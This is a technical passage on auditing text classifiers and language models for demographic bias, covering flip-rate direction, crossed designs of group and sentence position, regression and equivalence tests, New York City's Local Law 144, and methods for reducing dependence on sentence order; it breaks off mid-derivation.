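Equal flip rates do not rule out bias. Suppose a name swap and a harmless edit each flip 8% of decisions, but the classifier shortlists 400 of the applications with group A names and only 350 of the same applications with group B names. A tester who compared only the flip rates would conclude that the name swap was no worse than the harmless edit.

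The number of flips is still worth reporting because it shows how unstable the classifier is. The net effect on the group is the difference between the number of flips in each direction, divided by the number of texts. Here it is 5 percentage points for the name swap and 0.2 percentage points for the reordering.

### Direction and frequency in a real audit

Young and Matthews (2026) found a similar contrast in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of hospital triage. They gave language models short descriptions of emergency patients and asked them to rate how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 to 5. The descriptions combined real clinical data with invented first names. The researchers made a male and a female version of the description for each of 9,346 patients, leaving out complaints specific to one sex.

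This table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1. A ratio of 2 would mean the female version received the less urgent rating twice as often as the male version.

| Difference between the two versions | Flip rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Name, gender and age removed from both | 11.9% | 1.00 |

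(In the first row, both versions have the same gender, so the ratio shows only that the flips had no overall direction.)

The flip rate barely changes from row to row, but the ratio changes a lot. In the last row, the name, gender and age are gone and the pronouns are neutral, so the two versions of each description should be practically identical. The 11.9% is probably mostly random variation, even though the temperature was 0. The researchers ran a separate same-input control only for Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 2 of 499 ratings. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the flip rate gives almost no sign that gender matters, but the direction of the flips shows a clear disadvantage for women. It was greatest among patients with chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men.

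Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate in the study, 43.8%, but its ratio was only 0.92, a slight tilt against men. The net effect, calculated from these figures, was about 1.8% of pairs for Nemotron and 4.4% for DeepSeek. Ranking the models by flip rate would therefore have put Nemotron first, even though it was less biased than DeepSeek.

An overall ratio can also hide bias within subgroups. GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio was 1.11, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. But the ratio was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over, so opposite effects may have partly cancelled out. A tester who checks many subgroups needs to allow for the number of comparisons, since a few uneven splits will occur by chance.

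Some audits use only the flip rate. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 language models on decisions in ten areas, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Changing punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, while demographic swaps flipped an average of only 2.2%. The researchers concluded that safeguards against demographic bias were broadly effective. However, the 2.2% represents about 24 flips across all the models and areas, and the rate would have been the same if all 24 had gone against one group.

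Harmless edits can also shift judgments more in one direction than the other. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spellings and other surface noise to 3,822 texts about pairs of people. Four language models judged whether each text supported one person, the other or neither as the answer to a question that could invite a stereotype. The noise was far more likely, by up to 120 times, to change a judgment from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse. Testers therefore can't assume that a harmless edit flips judgments equally in both directions, and should also report the direction of the flips.

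If harmless edits tend to move scores in one direction, this is a particular problem when every original application has a group A name and every edited one has a group B name. If editing alone tends to lower scores, for example, group B will seem to be at a disadvantage. Inserting both names into the same template, as in the invented audit, avoids this. With real applications, the tester can swap names in both directions and use the regression.

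### Objections to the comparison

Paraphrases may change a text's meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a small wording change in a medical text can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. If some paraphrases should change the answer, the baseline is too high, and researchers can mistake real bias for ordinary sensitivity to wording. Having people label a sample of the paraphrases, as for reordered texts, would reveal some of these cases.

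A name swap can also be compared with a swap within the same group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. This changes the same part of the text by a similar amount, but names from the same group can differ in how familiar they are or what social class they suggest. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compares name swaps with other small changes, such as replacing Harvard with Stanford, and warns that institutions may also carry social associations. Because no single edit is a perfect placebo, it is better to use more than one.

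The baseline also has to run on the same system as the demographic test. Young and Matthews found that changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's ratings, while changing both name and gender flipped 11.7%. It would be surprising if the larger edit had the smaller effect. They ran the two tests through different providers, which may account for some of the difference.

A second objection is that a null result can still leave room for an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the name swap in the invented audit had changed 41 decisions one way and 39 the other. The net effect would be 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +2.0. The tester could not rule out a disadvantage of almost two points, which could mean nearly 1,000 additional rejections for an employer with 50,000 applicants.

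*The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes two ways to make a null result more informative. The researchers planted artificial differences between groups in their data and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also decided in advance the smallest effect that would matter, which was 0.067 positions in a ranking of four job candidates. The data later ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. The study could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or medical triage, so its conclusion about rankings applies only to hiring.

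Even a precise null result applies only to the demographic signal that the tester changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same demographic group had only partly overlapping effects, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A classifier could ignore names and still respond to dialect or to a direct statement of someone's race.

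Balanced flips can also be unfair. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a hiring audit, JobFair, that separates bias in the average score from bias in how widely scores vary. Two groups could have the same average score while decisions about one are much less predictable. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can give identical scores to every swapped pair and still be less accurate on the texts that actually mention one group.

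Comparing a demographic edit with harmless edits can help to identify the cause of a flip, but it doesn't make the flip acceptable. A developer might argue that a classifier which reacts to everything is fragile rather than biased, but a patient whose diagnosis changes with a pronoun is no better off because a synonym could have changed it too.

Models can also be sensitive to the order of answer options and still show a consistent bias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models that return a decision with a probability. Swapping two answer options changed up to 72.6% of a model's choices. Yet of 143 bias scores, one for each combination of model setup and social category, 97 were significant, and 94 of those favoured the stereotype.

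In the invented audit, the name swap flipped 15 predictions against group A and 65 against group B. If better training removed 15 flips in each direction, the classifier would be less fragile, but the remaining 50 flips would all be against group B.

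## Varying group and sentence position together in an audit

The demographic swaps in the previous section changed a name or pronoun but left it in the same place. If a classifier gives extra weight to the opening, its response to a sentence about an applicant's background may depend on where that sentence appears. An audit that uses only one sentence order could then find a large bias or none, depending on the order chosen.

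Suppose each application contains the sentence "I volunteer at the Group A community centre", or the same sentence with "Group B", and the tester places it first, in the middle or last. The table shows the share of applications that the classifier shortlists. (The groups and rates are invented.)

| Position of the identity sentence | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 50% | 12 |
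| Middle | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Last | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 56% | 4 |

A tester who always put the sentence first would report a gap of 12 points, and one who always put it last would report none. The average gap of 4 points doesn't match the gap in any of the three layouts. It also weights the layouts equally, although applicants may not use them equally often. If 80% of both groups put the sentence first, the overall gap would be 9.6 points.

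### Crossing group and position

A crossed design tests every group in every position. With two groups and three positions, the tester makes six versions of each application, so 500 applications require 3,000 predictions. Each group appears in each position with the same 500 applications, so a gap between groups can't come from one group having stronger applications.

The identity sentence has to make sense in all three positions, and the other sentences should keep their relative order, as in a position sweep. Moving the identity sentence still shifts the others, but it shifts them equally for both groups.

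A neutral sentence, such as "I volunteer at the town library", can serve as a third group. If applications with this sentence have shortlisting rates of 62%, 60% and 58%, the 12-point gap is probably a penalty for group B rather than a bonus for group A. Matched paraphrases, as in the previous section, would show whether any edit to the opening sentence matters more than the same edit elsewhere.

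A tester who can run only two predictions per application can randomly assign a third of the applications to each position and run both group versions of each application. Every gap still comes from comparing two versions of the same application, but comparisons between positions now involve different applications, so they are less precise.

A gap of zero in the last position may mean that the classifier treats the groups equally, or that the identity sentence had no influence there, for example because the software cut off the end of the text. If the classifier is a language model, the tester can ask it in a separate request which group the applicant belongs to. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on résumés with names and other cues from six racial and ethnic groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions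 as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and White versions of those résumés therefore largely means comparing résumés whose group is clear to the models with résumés whose group is not.

The same study shows why it is worth crossing factors that normally occur together. Keita and colleagues gave five language models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked them to estimate salaries as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions differed in both their headers (names, titles and pronouns) and their descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

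The researchers then varied the header and the wording separately on 300 résumés, using four of the models. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male header raised it in only four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A tester who saw only the main result could easily have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's apparent gender. Some of these models, including GPT-3.5, are old, and the results apply to only one layout because every résumé ended with its clause about affiliations.

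### Reading the results

A crossed audit can show a group effect, a position effect, an interaction between the two, or a combination of these. The table shows invented shortlisting rates when the identity sentence comes first, in the middle or last.

| Pattern | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group effect only | 60%, 60%, 60% | 56%, 56%, 56% |
| Position effect only | 62%, 60%, 58% | 62%, 60%, 58% |
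| Interaction | 62%, 60%, 58% | 50%, 60%, 58% |

With a group effect alone, the gap between groups is the same in every position. With a position effect alone, moving the sentence changes both groups' rates by the same amount, so there is no gap. With an interaction, the gap depends on the position. The group-only and interaction patterns both have an average gap of 4 points, but in the first, group B is 4 points behind in every layout, while in the second, only group B applicants who open with the identity sentence are behind, by 12 points. The interaction is still bias against group B, because group A applicants who use the same layout don't receive the same penalty.

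A regression can estimate these effects together. Let B be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Let M be 1 if the identity sentence is in the middle, and L be 1 if it is last. Then the outcome y for one version of document d is

y = β₀ + β₁B + β₂M + β₃L + β₄(B × M) + β₅(B × L) + u_d + error

In the invented audit, the coefficients in percentage points are β₀ = 62, β₁ = −12, β₂ = −2, β₃ = −4, β₄ = 12, and β₅ = 12. For example, group B's rate with the sentence in the middle is 62 − 12 − 2 + 12 = 60.

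With this coding, β₁ is the group effect when the identity sentence comes first, but it is easy to misread as the overall group effect. The average effect is β₁ + (β₄ + β₅)/3 = −12 + 8 = −4. If a report gives only "the coefficient for group", readers can't tell which of the two numbers it is.

The term u_d is a random effect that adjusts for each document's overall strength, so the regression doesn't treat six versions of one application as six unrelated applicants. If the audit uses several names for each group, the model should also include a random effect for name, or the effect of one unusual name could look like a group effect. This model still assumes that the gap is the same size for every document. Letting the gap vary by document, or resampling whole documents with the bootstrap, avoids that assumption.

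For labels, testers often use logistic regression, which models log odds instead of percentages. This choice can affect the interaction between group and position. If the two groups' rates are 60% and 50% in one position and 94% and 90% in another, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, but grows from 0.41 to 0.55 in log odds. The interaction in the invented audit doesn't have this problem, because a gap of zero is zero on both scales.

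Interactions also take more data to detect. Suppose the tester compares the gap in first position with the average of the other two gaps. If the three gap estimates are independent and equally precise, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 4.5 times as many applications as detecting a 4-point average gap. An audit just large enough to find a group effect could easily miss an interaction of the same size.

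Choices other than layout can also change an audit's verdict. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three small open models on five benchmarks, two of them about social bias, under up to 48 combinations of prompt, decoding setting, worked examples and scoring rule. On every benchmark, changing the combination could reverse which of two models scored higher. Crossing every factor is impractical, so it makes sense to cross those that will vary in real use and report the settings of the rest.

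### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* is the most thorough recent example of a balanced audit. They moved whole candidates within a list, not sentences within an application, so their results don't show how sentence order affects a classifier. But their methods would work equally well for sentences.

In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, language models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

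For each area, the audit paired each of 12 base profiles with each of 40 names, giving 480 applications. There were five names for each combination of gender and racial group, with four racial groups in total. The models rated each application from 1 to 5 and, separately, made a yes-or-no decision about it. They also ranked candidates in sets of four.

The models ranked four copies of one profile as equal every time, whether the copies differed only in name or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so these rankings were uninformative. When asked about the purpose of such requests, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on sets of four profiles of different quality, which the models described as such tests only 2% of the time.

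When profiles differ in quality, one group could get better profiles or better places in the list. The researchers prevented this with Graeco-Latin squares, which balance several factors at once. In the illustrative square below, each number is the quality level of a profile.

| Request | Listed 1st | Listed 2nd | Listed 3rd | Listed 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 2 |
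| 2 | Black, 2 | White, 4 | Asian, 3 | Hispanic, 1 |
| 3 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 1 | White, 2 | Black, 4 |
| 4 | Asian, 4 | Hispanic, 2 | Black, 1 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in each position and once at each quality level, and each quality level appears once in each position. This design takes four requests, whereas testing all 64 combinations of group, position and quality would take 16.

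This square can separate the average effects of group and place, but it can't show whether being first helps one group more than another, because the White candidate in first place always has quality level 1 and the Asian candidate in first place always has level 4. Testing the interaction between group and place requires more squares with different pairings.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-named ones (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage in the charity benchmark. The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear in any of the three areas, although its intervals were wide.

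Being listed first gave an average improvement of 0.11 places. Measured in standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was larger. The safer conclusion is that position mattered about as much as any demographic signal in the study.

Balancing kept this position effect out of the comparisons between groups, but the paper reports no test of whether the group effects depended on position in the list. Without such a test, an analysis of the invented applications would show the average gap of 4 points but not the gap of 12.

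### Planted disparities and equivalence tests

Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check what their audit could detect. The disparities came in four sizes, measured in standard deviations.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

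Only the two larger disparities produced results clearly above zero, and the effects under dispute in this field are often smaller than that.

A disparity planted to test an audit of sentence position should have the shape that the tester wants to detect. The tester can lower group B's recorded scores by a fixed amount only where the identity sentence comes first, then rerun the regression. If the regression doesn't recover this interaction between group and position, the audit needs more applications. This check requires no new runs of the classifier.

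The researchers used an equivalence test to rule out a hiring penalty large enough to matter. The tester sets a margin in advance, and the test rules out effects of that size or larger only if the entire 90% interval for the estimate falls between the negative and positive values of that margin.

The margin was 0.067 places, but the first 150 sets of candidates could only rule out effects above 0.174 places. It took 600 more sets to lower this limit to 0.052. The researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, so the test is weaker than one planned from the start, but they had fixed the margin before running the extension.

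A crossed audit needs an equivalence test for each position as well as for the average. The average gap of 4 points in the invented audit would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points and enough data, even though group B's applicants lose 12 points when they open with the identity sentence.

### A reversal caused by the applications

The racial difference mentioned in the previous section, which was 0.32 rating points and almost vanished, went against Black-named applicants. It therefore looked like the reversal Vohra and Ravikiran set out to find, caused by the reworded instructions.

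However, the applications with Black names in this part of the audit were weaker, averaging 2.96 points at baseline against 3.39 for those with White names. On the same applications, the rewording caused a difference of −0.01. When the researchers repeated the test with every application appearing equally often with each group, the difference was +0.01.

The schedule had paired each application with only some of the names, which is an easy mistake to make. If a program steps through 12 applications and 40 names in parallel, the first application gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, and is never paired with more than 10 of the 40, because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4. Similarly, a program that steps through 300 applications and three positions in parallel will put the identity sentence in the same place every time it returns to a given application. Before running an audit, the tester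 should count how often each application appears with each group and position.

### When one group's decisions depend more on order

Two groups can have the same shortlisting rate in every layout while one group's decisions are much less stable. Suppose a classifier labels 100 applicants from each group, with six sentence orders per applicant. (These figures are also invented.)

| Result | Group A | Group B |
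|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted in all six orders | 55 | 40 |
| Rejected in all six orders | 35 | 20 |
| Shortlisted in three, rejected in three | 10 | 40 |
| Average shortlisting rate | 60% | 60% |
| Any-flip rate | 10% | 40% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 6% | 24% |

The regression may miss this unequal fragility completely. If the orders that help one group B applicant hurt another, group B's rate can be 60% in all six orders, and the averages can show no group effect, position effect or interaction. The tester has to compare the groups' flip rates directly, using the same documents for both groups and a control for each that reruns identical inputs.

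A higher flip rate for group B doesn't by itself show the cause. Reordering may change group B's scores more, or it may change both groups' scores equally while more of group B's scores lie near the threshold. Comparing the groups' average change in logit would help separate these explanations. With real applications, one group's texts might also be longer or arranged differently, so the comparison should use matched documents.

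Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the same problem with a different source of instability. They retrained classifiers on different random samples of the same training data and checked whether the resulting models agreed about each person. They didn't vary sentence order, and their data consisted of tables rather than texts. If B₀ of the B models predict one label and B₁ predict the other, a person's self-consistency is

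SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree, or one minus the pairwise disagreement. A tester can apply it to sentence order by replacing the B models with K orderings. In the invented example, average self-consistency is 0.94 for group A and 0.76 for group B.

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They trained 101 random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that roughly a fifth or more of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was about 0.5, so the models split almost evenly. But predictions were almost equally unstable across racial groups.

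In Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women. The researchers measured a difference of 0.127 between the two groups' distributions, compared with 0.007 in COMPAS. The same measure gives 0.18 for the invented applicants. The researchers rarely found such inequality in their experiments, but its rarity there is little evidence about text classifiers and sentence order.

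One study found that much of the apparent unfairness in standard datasets came from relying on one or a few trained models. When the researchers combined many models and made no prediction where the models disagreed too much, error rates were close to equal across groups in almost every task. These error rates leave out the people for whom the system made no prediction, so they don't show that the whole decision process would be fair.

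### Whether unequal fragility is unfair

Cooper and colleagues consider arbitrary decisions unfair in themselves and argue that arbitrariness can become discrimination when it is systematically worse for one group. Someone could object that group B in the invented example loses nothing on average. An applicant may even prefer a decision that depends on sentence order to certain rejection.

But groups with equal shortlisting rates can have unequal error rates. Suppose 60 applicants in each group are qualified, including everyone the classifier always shortlists and half of those whose label depends on sentence order. On average, the classifier then shortlists 96% of qualified applicants from group A but only 83% from group B. It also shortlists 25% of unqualified applicants from group B, compared with 6% from group A, but this does not compensate the qualified applicants they displace.

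This gives a strong reason to treat unequal fragility as a fairness problem when a correct label exists and does not depend on sentence order. The case is less clear when the affected applicants are borderline and any reasonable employer might decide either way. Even then, applicants who can afford advice on arranging an application may gain an advantage unrelated to the job.

A tester should report each group's instability as well as the difference between groups, because equal rates can still be high. A developer could equalise the any-flip rates by making the classifier less stable for group A, which would help nobody. COMPAS also shows that predictions can be equally unstable for different groups and still be arbitrary for a large share of people.

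Sending unstable cases to human reviewers can create another inequality. In the Old Adult experiment, one version of the system abstained more often for men than for women. The researchers consider this arguably better than giving men less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. In hiring, whether it is better probably depends on the quality and speed of the review. A careful reviewer could correct mistakes, but applicants could lose the job if the review is slow.

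### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. Then

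impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For software that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor reports the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two.

The combined table can reveal an interaction between sex and race. In the rule's own example, the lowest ratio is 0.979 in the table by sex and 0.84 in the table by race or ethnicity, but 0.789 for Native American women, of whom the software selected 7 out of 17. The rule requires no similar breakdown by layout, so the invented audits would produce these ratios for group B:

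| Invented case | Selection rates (A, B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Identity sentence always first | 62%, 50% | 0.81 |
| Three layouts equally common | 60%, 56% | 0.93 |
| Identity sentence always last | 58%, 58% | 1.00 |
| Group B's labels depend more on order | 60%, 60% | 1.00 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Even the 12-point gap would narrowly pass. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, explains that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results.

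The audits normally use historical data, in which the software has scored each application in only one order. These data can't show whether another order would have changed the label, so they can't reveal flips or unequal fragility. Qualifications also differ between the groups, so a low ratio may reflect those differences, and a ratio near 1 may hide a penalty for a group with stronger applicants. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, similarly objects that group ratios can't identify which decisions the software would have changed if the protected characteristics had been different. Finding those decisions requires running the software again on altered applications.

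Pooling data can hide further differences. The department allows audits to pool data from several employers, even if they hire for different types of job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among the 772 jobs with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These differences were between jobs rather than sentence positions, but averaging hid them in the same way.

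DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

The rule's required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor could make the audit more informative by adding a crossed test to the usual tables. An employer without enough historical data may use test data instead, and the department has set no requirements for how to construct it. Such an employer could ask the auditor to include every group in every position in the test data from the start.

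## Reducing dependence on sentence order

To make a classifier depend less on sentence order, a developer can change the text before classification, combine several scores, or retrain the model. The right choice depends partly on what causes the dependence. If the software cuts off the ends of long texts, for example, raising the input limit may be enough. The other remedies differ in the resources they require and in how much useful information they discard.

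| Remedy | Order sensitivity | Extra cost | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all orderings | removed | n! runs per text | meaning that depends on order |
| Average K random orderings | reduced | K runs per text | the same |
| Score sentences separately | removed | n short runs per text | relations between sentences |
| Sort the sentences | removed | almost none | natural order |
| Train on shuffled copies | usually reduced | longer training | often accuracy |
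| Reward correct answers across orderings | slightly reduced | about four times the training time | little in tests so far |
| Change the prompt | unpredictable | longer prompts or answers | sometimes stability |

### Order averaging

Order averaging scores several orderings of a text and uses the mean. With all n! orderings, the new score is

f̄(x) = (1/n!) Σ_π f(πx)

This score is exactly order invariant. If an applicant submits the same sentences in another order, σx, the average is over the scores f(πσx). As π runs through all n! reorderings, πσ also runs through each of them once, so the sum has the same terms and f̄(σx) = f̄(x).

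If some sentences depend on others, the average should include only arrangements that keep those sentences together in blocks, such as the 24 arrangements of the message to the landlord. The program has to identify the same blocks whatever order the message arrives in, or the average could still depend on that order.

Ten movable sentences would require more than 3.6 million runs, so in practice a developer averages K random orderings. If the scores of individual orderings have variance σ², and the K orderings are independent, the variance of their average is

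(1/K²) × Kσ² = σ²/K

The six scores of the invented job application have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. If these scores are typical, the average of six random orderings has a standard deviation of 0.14/√6, or about 0.057, and would fall below the threshold of 0.50 less than 1% of the time. For an application with the same spread but a true average of 0.51, the six-ordering average would fall below the threshold about 43% of the time, so sampling still leaves some flips near the threshold.

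A developer can remove these remaining flips by sorting the sentences and then always applying the same K shuffles. Every version of the application then produces the same K texts and the same average, although this may differ from the average over all orderings.

Averaging also reveals some confident reversals. The application that scored 0.96 in one order and 0.07 in another has an average of 0.515, so it would go to a human reviewer under the rule for scores from 0.40 to 0.60.

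The average score is also more accurate in one sense. If y is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, then

average of (f − y)² over orderings = (f̄ − y)² + σ²

Averaging therefore lowers the expected squared error by σ². It doesn't guarantee better labels, because a classifier that is right in only two of six orderings will usually be wrong after averaging.

Paruchuri and colleagues measured how majority voting across orderings affected the accuracy of two Gemini models. Averaged over 26 combinations of model and test, accuracy was 62.9% with one ordering, 64.8% with a majority vote over three and 64.0% with a majority vote over six. Picking the best ordering for every question would have raised accuracy to only 67.4%, so reordering could not have fixed most of the errors.

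Running a model six times may take very little compute for a small encoder but can take a lot for a large language model. In *Learning from Emptiness*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive method for models that rank search results. They ran the model once on the real list and once with every document blank. Since the blank documents were identical, any bias toward some of them had to come from their positions or their numbers. They subtracted this bias from the model's probabilities, with a larger correction when the model was less certain.

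On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat averaging over ten shuffles, and the mean score on five web-search tests rose from 0.499 to 0.549. The larger Qwen2.5-7B got worse on two of those tests. The method needs access to probabilities. It also doesn't carry over directly to text classification, because blanking a job application would show which label the classifier is biased toward by default, but not how much weight it gives to the opening sentence.

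### Pooling separate scores

Another way to achieve invariance is to score each sentence separately and combine the results:

f(x) = (g(s₁) + … + g(s_n)) / n

A classifier can score each sentence separately and add the scores, so that reordering the sentences doesn't change the total. This requires one short run of the model per sentence, and no sentence can affect another's score.

Scoring each sentence alone fails when the correct label depends on sentence order. In the invented film review, the label depended on which critic's view came just before "But I disagree", yet a classifier that scores sentences separately must give both versions the same label. Scoring blocks of sentences preserves the relations inside each block, but the developer needs a reliable way to find the blocks.

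The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a classifier scores the four blocks of the landlord's message for urgency, giving 0.97 to the boiler and the smell of gas, 0.05 to the tap, 0.30 to the damp, and 0.05 to the door. With a threshold of 0.50, the message would be routine if the classifier used the mean (0.34) and urgent if it used the maximum (0.97). Using the maximum makes sense when one serious problem is enough to make a message urgent, but it also gives longer messages more chances to trigger a false alarm.

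Some methods build a similar separation into the language model. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) describes a method that gives parallel segments of a prompt the same positions and prevents them from attending to one another. The output is then provably independent of their order, and the model needs no retraining. But according to *RoToR* (2025), this isolation makes it hard to combine information from different segments, especially when there are many.

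A method called PINE lets the segments interact. It processes each segment as if it came last and arranges the others by relevance, using attention scores calculated without position information. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes the architecture, replacing the usual positions and the restriction to earlier tokens with versions that keep the order within each segment but not between segments. The paper proves that the resulting model is invariant to segment order, though because of rounding errors, it has to run at higher numerical precision for this to hold exactly.

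A proof about a method doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation works. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied PINE to a small Llama model on a sentiment task, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.2%. The average share of an input's orderings that gave its most common answer also fell, from 99.1% to 91.5%. An exactly invariant model would have scored 100% on this second measure, so something in their setup must have broken the guarantee.

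### Sorting into a fixed order

Sorting the sentences alphabetically before classification is the easiest way to remove flips, because every ordering of a text's sentences then produces the same input. The classifier itself may still respond to order.

Sorting the sentences into a fixed order makes the decisions consistent but no more correct. In alphabetical order, the job application becomes A C B E D, with the hospital experience first. In reverse alphabetical order, it becomes D E B C A, with the spell out of work first and the hospital experience last. The classifier would probably shortlist the first version and reject the second. Both rules remove the flips, but they order the sentences without regard to the applicant's qualifications.

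Sorting can also make a classifier more sensitive to wording. If the applicant changes "I was out of work for eight months in 2023" to "For eight months in 2023, I was out of work", the meaning stays the same but the sentence moves from last place to first. Sorting by topic would avoid this problem if the program assigned both wordings to the same topic.

Extracting facts into a form with fixed fields, as the appendicitis system did, is a more careful version of the same idea, but the extracted facts can still differ between versions of a text.

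### Training on several orderings

Training can make a classifier less sensitive to sentence order without requiring extra runs when it is used. The simplest method is to add copies of each training text with the sentences shuffled and the label unchanged. This spreads the decisive sentences more evenly across positions, which helps keep the model from learning to favor certain positions. Reorderings that change the correct label should be left out.

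Shuffled copies don't directly penalise disagreement, since the model learns from each copy as a separate example. A developer can add a penalty:

loss = label loss + w × JSD(p, q)

Here p and q are the classifier's probabilities under two orderings, JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is about 0.70 for the application that scored 0.96 and 0.07, but only 0.001 for the borderline one that scored 0.52 and 0.48, so it would mainly correct confident reversals. It doesn't need labels, so the developer can also apply it to unlabelled texts. The label loss is still essential because a classifier that gave every text the same score would incur no penalty.

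Ben Amor and colleagues tested two training methods for models that label individual words. Random position shifting keeps the words in order but gives them later position numbers, so positions 1 to 5 might become 7 to 11. Context perturbation joins several training texts in different random orders, so that each word appears in different positions and surroundings.

Position shifting and context perturbation improved results by about 2% on three of the four datasets but did not help on the fourth, OntoNotes5.0. On CoNLL03, position shifting raised BERT's F1 for the tenth copy of a repeated sentence from 88.4 to 89.6, and context perturbation raised it to 90.0.

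Both methods would need care when applied to a text classifier. Position shifting moves the whole text but keeps its sentences in the same order, so it can give undertrained later positions more training but can't teach a model to ignore sentence order. It would have no effect on a model that uses only the distances between words. Context perturbation works for word labels because each word keeps its own label, but two joined film reviews may not have a single correct rating.

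### Dual Group Advantage Optimization

Chu and colleagues argue that training on shuffled copies can make models consistently wrong. Their alternative, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

For each question, the researchers created eight versions with the same material in different orders. The model answered each version once and received a reward R of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Let R̄ be the average reward for the eight versions of a question, and let b be the average for all the questions in the batch. Then the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer, is

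A = α(R̄ − b) + (1 − α)(R − R̄)

The first term favours questions that the model answers correctly in many orderings. The second favours correct answers over wrong ones to the same question. Training then rescales the advantages across the batch.

The main experiments used α = 0.5. At that value R̄ cancels out, leaving

A = ½(R − b)

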